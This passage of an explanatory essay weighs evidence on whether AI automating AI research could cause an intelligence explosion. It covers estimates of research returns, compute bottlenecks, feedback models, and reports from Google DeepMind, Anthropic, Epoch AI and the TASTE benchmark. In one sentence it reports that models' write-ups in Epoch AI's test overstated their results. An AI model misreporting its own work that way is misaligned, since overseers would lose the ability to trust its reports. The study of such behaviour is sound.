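| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
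| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (the logical solvers that some superoptimizers use) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the data behind it are weak. Erdil and colleagues estimated the rate of progress from another paper's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, by assuming that hardware speed doubled every two years.

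Estimates of r depend heavily on which researchers are counted. The number of researchers in a new field may grow quickly while the wider group whose ideas they borrow grows slowly, and counting the slower-growing group gives a higher r. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to choose between such measures. They also re-examined a well-known study of US productivity and found only weak evidence in its data that the number of researchers affected progress at all.

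### Many forecasts, few measurements

Forecasters have adapted these estimates to AI as a whole. Forethought started mainly from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it using judgment rather than measurements. It argued that combining gains from better training with gains from fine-tuning and better harnesses might double r, and that new abilities might double it again, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

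*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden combine r with three other quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from adding more researchers at once. An r above 1 might therefore produce only a short burst if software is close to its limits.

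Chan, Winter and colleagues make the most prominent use of estimates of r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose 22 authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

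These forecasts draw on a small set of related estimates, so they give one another little independent support. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and Ho also worked on the estimates for chess and vision. Ho and Whitfill got their range by counting published papers, which they point out misses borrowed ideas, such as a computer vision technique that language models now rely on.

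Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort for language models, based on OpenAI. From late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3 times a year and its spending on computing about 3.7 times. They gave staff a weight of one-third and computing two-thirds, so combined effort grew about 3.2 times a year. Training efficiency grew about 3 times a year, so the shortcut formula gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

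That result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates including 2.5-fold a year for training at the largest scale and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.8 under the first estimate and about 2 under the second.

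### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

Past researchers had more computing to experiment with every year. If the chips deserve part of the credit for progress, the estimates overstate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill write research effort as a mix of labor, L, and computing for experiments, K. With the same weights as before,

effort = L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)

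If K stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%, and the effective r is a third of the original. Estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, so progress would slow down.

Under this formula, a company can still make up for missing chips by running enough AI researchers. The effect would be worse if labor and computing were strong complements, like drivers and trucks, because extra researchers would soon have nothing to do. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could substitute for computing, but when they allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, the same data implied that the two were complements.

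The main reply to the objection is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. K then effectively grows with A, as L does, so the original r applies. Forethought adds that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and work on prompts and harnesses, which need little computing. AIDE2, for example, made all its gains in the harness.

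The reply works only if small experiments are informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, which is some evidence that they are. But if a company can trust a test only when it uses at least a tenth of the chips needed for its largest training run, then with the chips for that run it can do at most ten tests at once, however good its software gets. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to grow that way.

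Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could afford the second experiment at full scale.

Training takes time as well as chips. The longest runs last three months or more, and an AI researcher can't use a better model until it has finished training. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could use a factor of ten to train a larger model and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days. They would get smaller gains in ability in exchange for speed.

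### The loop while people are still in it

All this assumes that AI does all the research. At present people and AI share the work, so doubling A raises research effort by much less than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more terms, which measure how much a model's abilities rise when its software improves and how much research effort rises with those abilities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips.

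The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining results from many benchmarks. By one calculation, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups engineers report, a rough estimate of the actual gain per point is about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which plays the same role as the feedback gain k in Yudkowsky's series. If k stayed at 0.6, AI progress would eventually run at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the pace that growth in staff and chips would produce without the feedback. Progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding staff and chips. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that can't yet sustain progress on its own.

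*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more AI researchers helps little if they all have to wait for the same human decision. The paper leaves the other main obstacle, computing bottlenecks, for later work.

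Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the job that are easy to check and is then limited by the parts that are harder to check. For example, if a kernel already runs at 50% of the hardware's limit, AI research can make it at most twice as fast. A feedback loop that runs mainly through kernels could therefore be above the threshold for a while and then stop.

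### Gain, delay and rising difficulty

An improvement also takes time to come back as better research. Burtsev models this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) with a number like the reproduction number of a disease:

reproduction number = gain × share that survives / rise in difficulty

The gain from an improvement in AI is how much it would raise the productivity of later research. Testing, human review and deployment reduce this gain. The improvement also uses up an easy idea, which makes later research harder.

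Suppose an improvement would make research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit is realized, and rising difficulty makes research 8% less productive. The reproduction number is 6/8, or 0.75, so the effect of the improvement fades from one generation of AI to the next. If faster review raised the realized share to 90%, the number would be 9/8, or 1.125, and the effect would grow even though the AI itself would be no more intelligent.

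In Burtsev's basic model, extra spending doesn't change the strength of the feedback, because a company that does research twice as fast also uses up easy ideas twice as fast. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself. A loop whose feedback strength has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

The delay between generations limits how fast the effect can grow, though it doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between generations, the effect grows by at most 20% every six months, however many chips the company buys. If improvements become harder to find, the number can later fall back below 1 and end the acceleration, unless somebody finds a new approach.

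Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each is below 1 on its own, but together they reach 1.1, which a measurement inside one company could miss. Burtsev's scenarios use chosen values rather than measured ones, so they show only what could happen.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

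To calculate r for a real AI company, outsiders would need to know how fast its software efficiency is growing and how its spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers is changing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures. They found no data on the computing that companies use to run AI researchers. Most of what companies have published is about how much of the work AI does.

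In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

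A steady line is evidence against a large acceleration so far, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the growth model, progress slows unless research effort keeps rising, so help from AI could be partly why the line stayed straight. The index also wouldn't show small gains, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time.

Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI could be a major contributor without having raised the overall rate of progress, or the situation could have changed in the meantime. The company could find out which by running Yudkowsky's windfall test on its own researchers.

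### Four times the output at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures lines of code without accounting for quality.

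In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a true fourfold gain in output wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. With a = 0.6, four times the effort makes progress about 2.3 times as fast (4^0.6). If labor counts for only a third of research effort and computing stays the same, the factor falls to about 1.3 (4^0.2). These exponents are illustrative, but with values like these, Anthropic's staff could report a huge change in their work while the company's overall progress barely departs from its trend. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude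 produces code so quickly.

Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure that is closer to what the growth model requires. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This increase was very fast, but people were still more closely involved in the other 74%, so effort was not yet proportional to A.

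Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

This is strong evidence that the models have become much better at optimizing code. However, every model starts from the same unoptimized program, so the test can't show how quickly improvements get harder to find in real AI development (b), and therefore can't determine r. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and doesn't carry over to real training.

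In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models, which is the difficulty that worries people who think experiments need more chips.

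### Finding a new method

AI companies also need new methods, not only faster versions of existing ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

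Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores may reflect recall as well as invention. Prime Intellect's agents similarly got stuck until people published new ideas. To rule out recall, a rerun would need a method that nobody had published before the models' training ended.

Epoch AI's result suggests that AI couldn't yet replace people in this part of the research, so the assumption that E is proportional to A didn't hold for these models. It provides little evidence about what r would be once AI could do the whole job, and it comes from only one task. That task was more open than the easily verified ones that Kapoor and colleagues find in most evaluations, but a benchmark could still score the answer.

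### Choosing what to work on

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic took real sessions in which its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of the 129 cases, and that of Mythos Preview, released about five months later, in 64%.

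Anthropic had chosen moments when the person's decision was poor. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' judgment of whole research proposals by having them pick which of two AI safety proposals experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 25 tries, and reporting the best of several models makes a chance result more likely.

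Wang (2026) reran the test on newer models in November, and they did no better (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). They scored near or below chance, though they were far better than their predecessors at programming and mathematics. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a small improvement, but it probably would have detected a large one.

TASTE tests one of the tasks that people still do, so it doesn't measure r either. If people keep doing that task, it limits how much research effort better software can add. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because the experts may be wrong about which proposal would work. A more direct test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but this would take two research projects per question.
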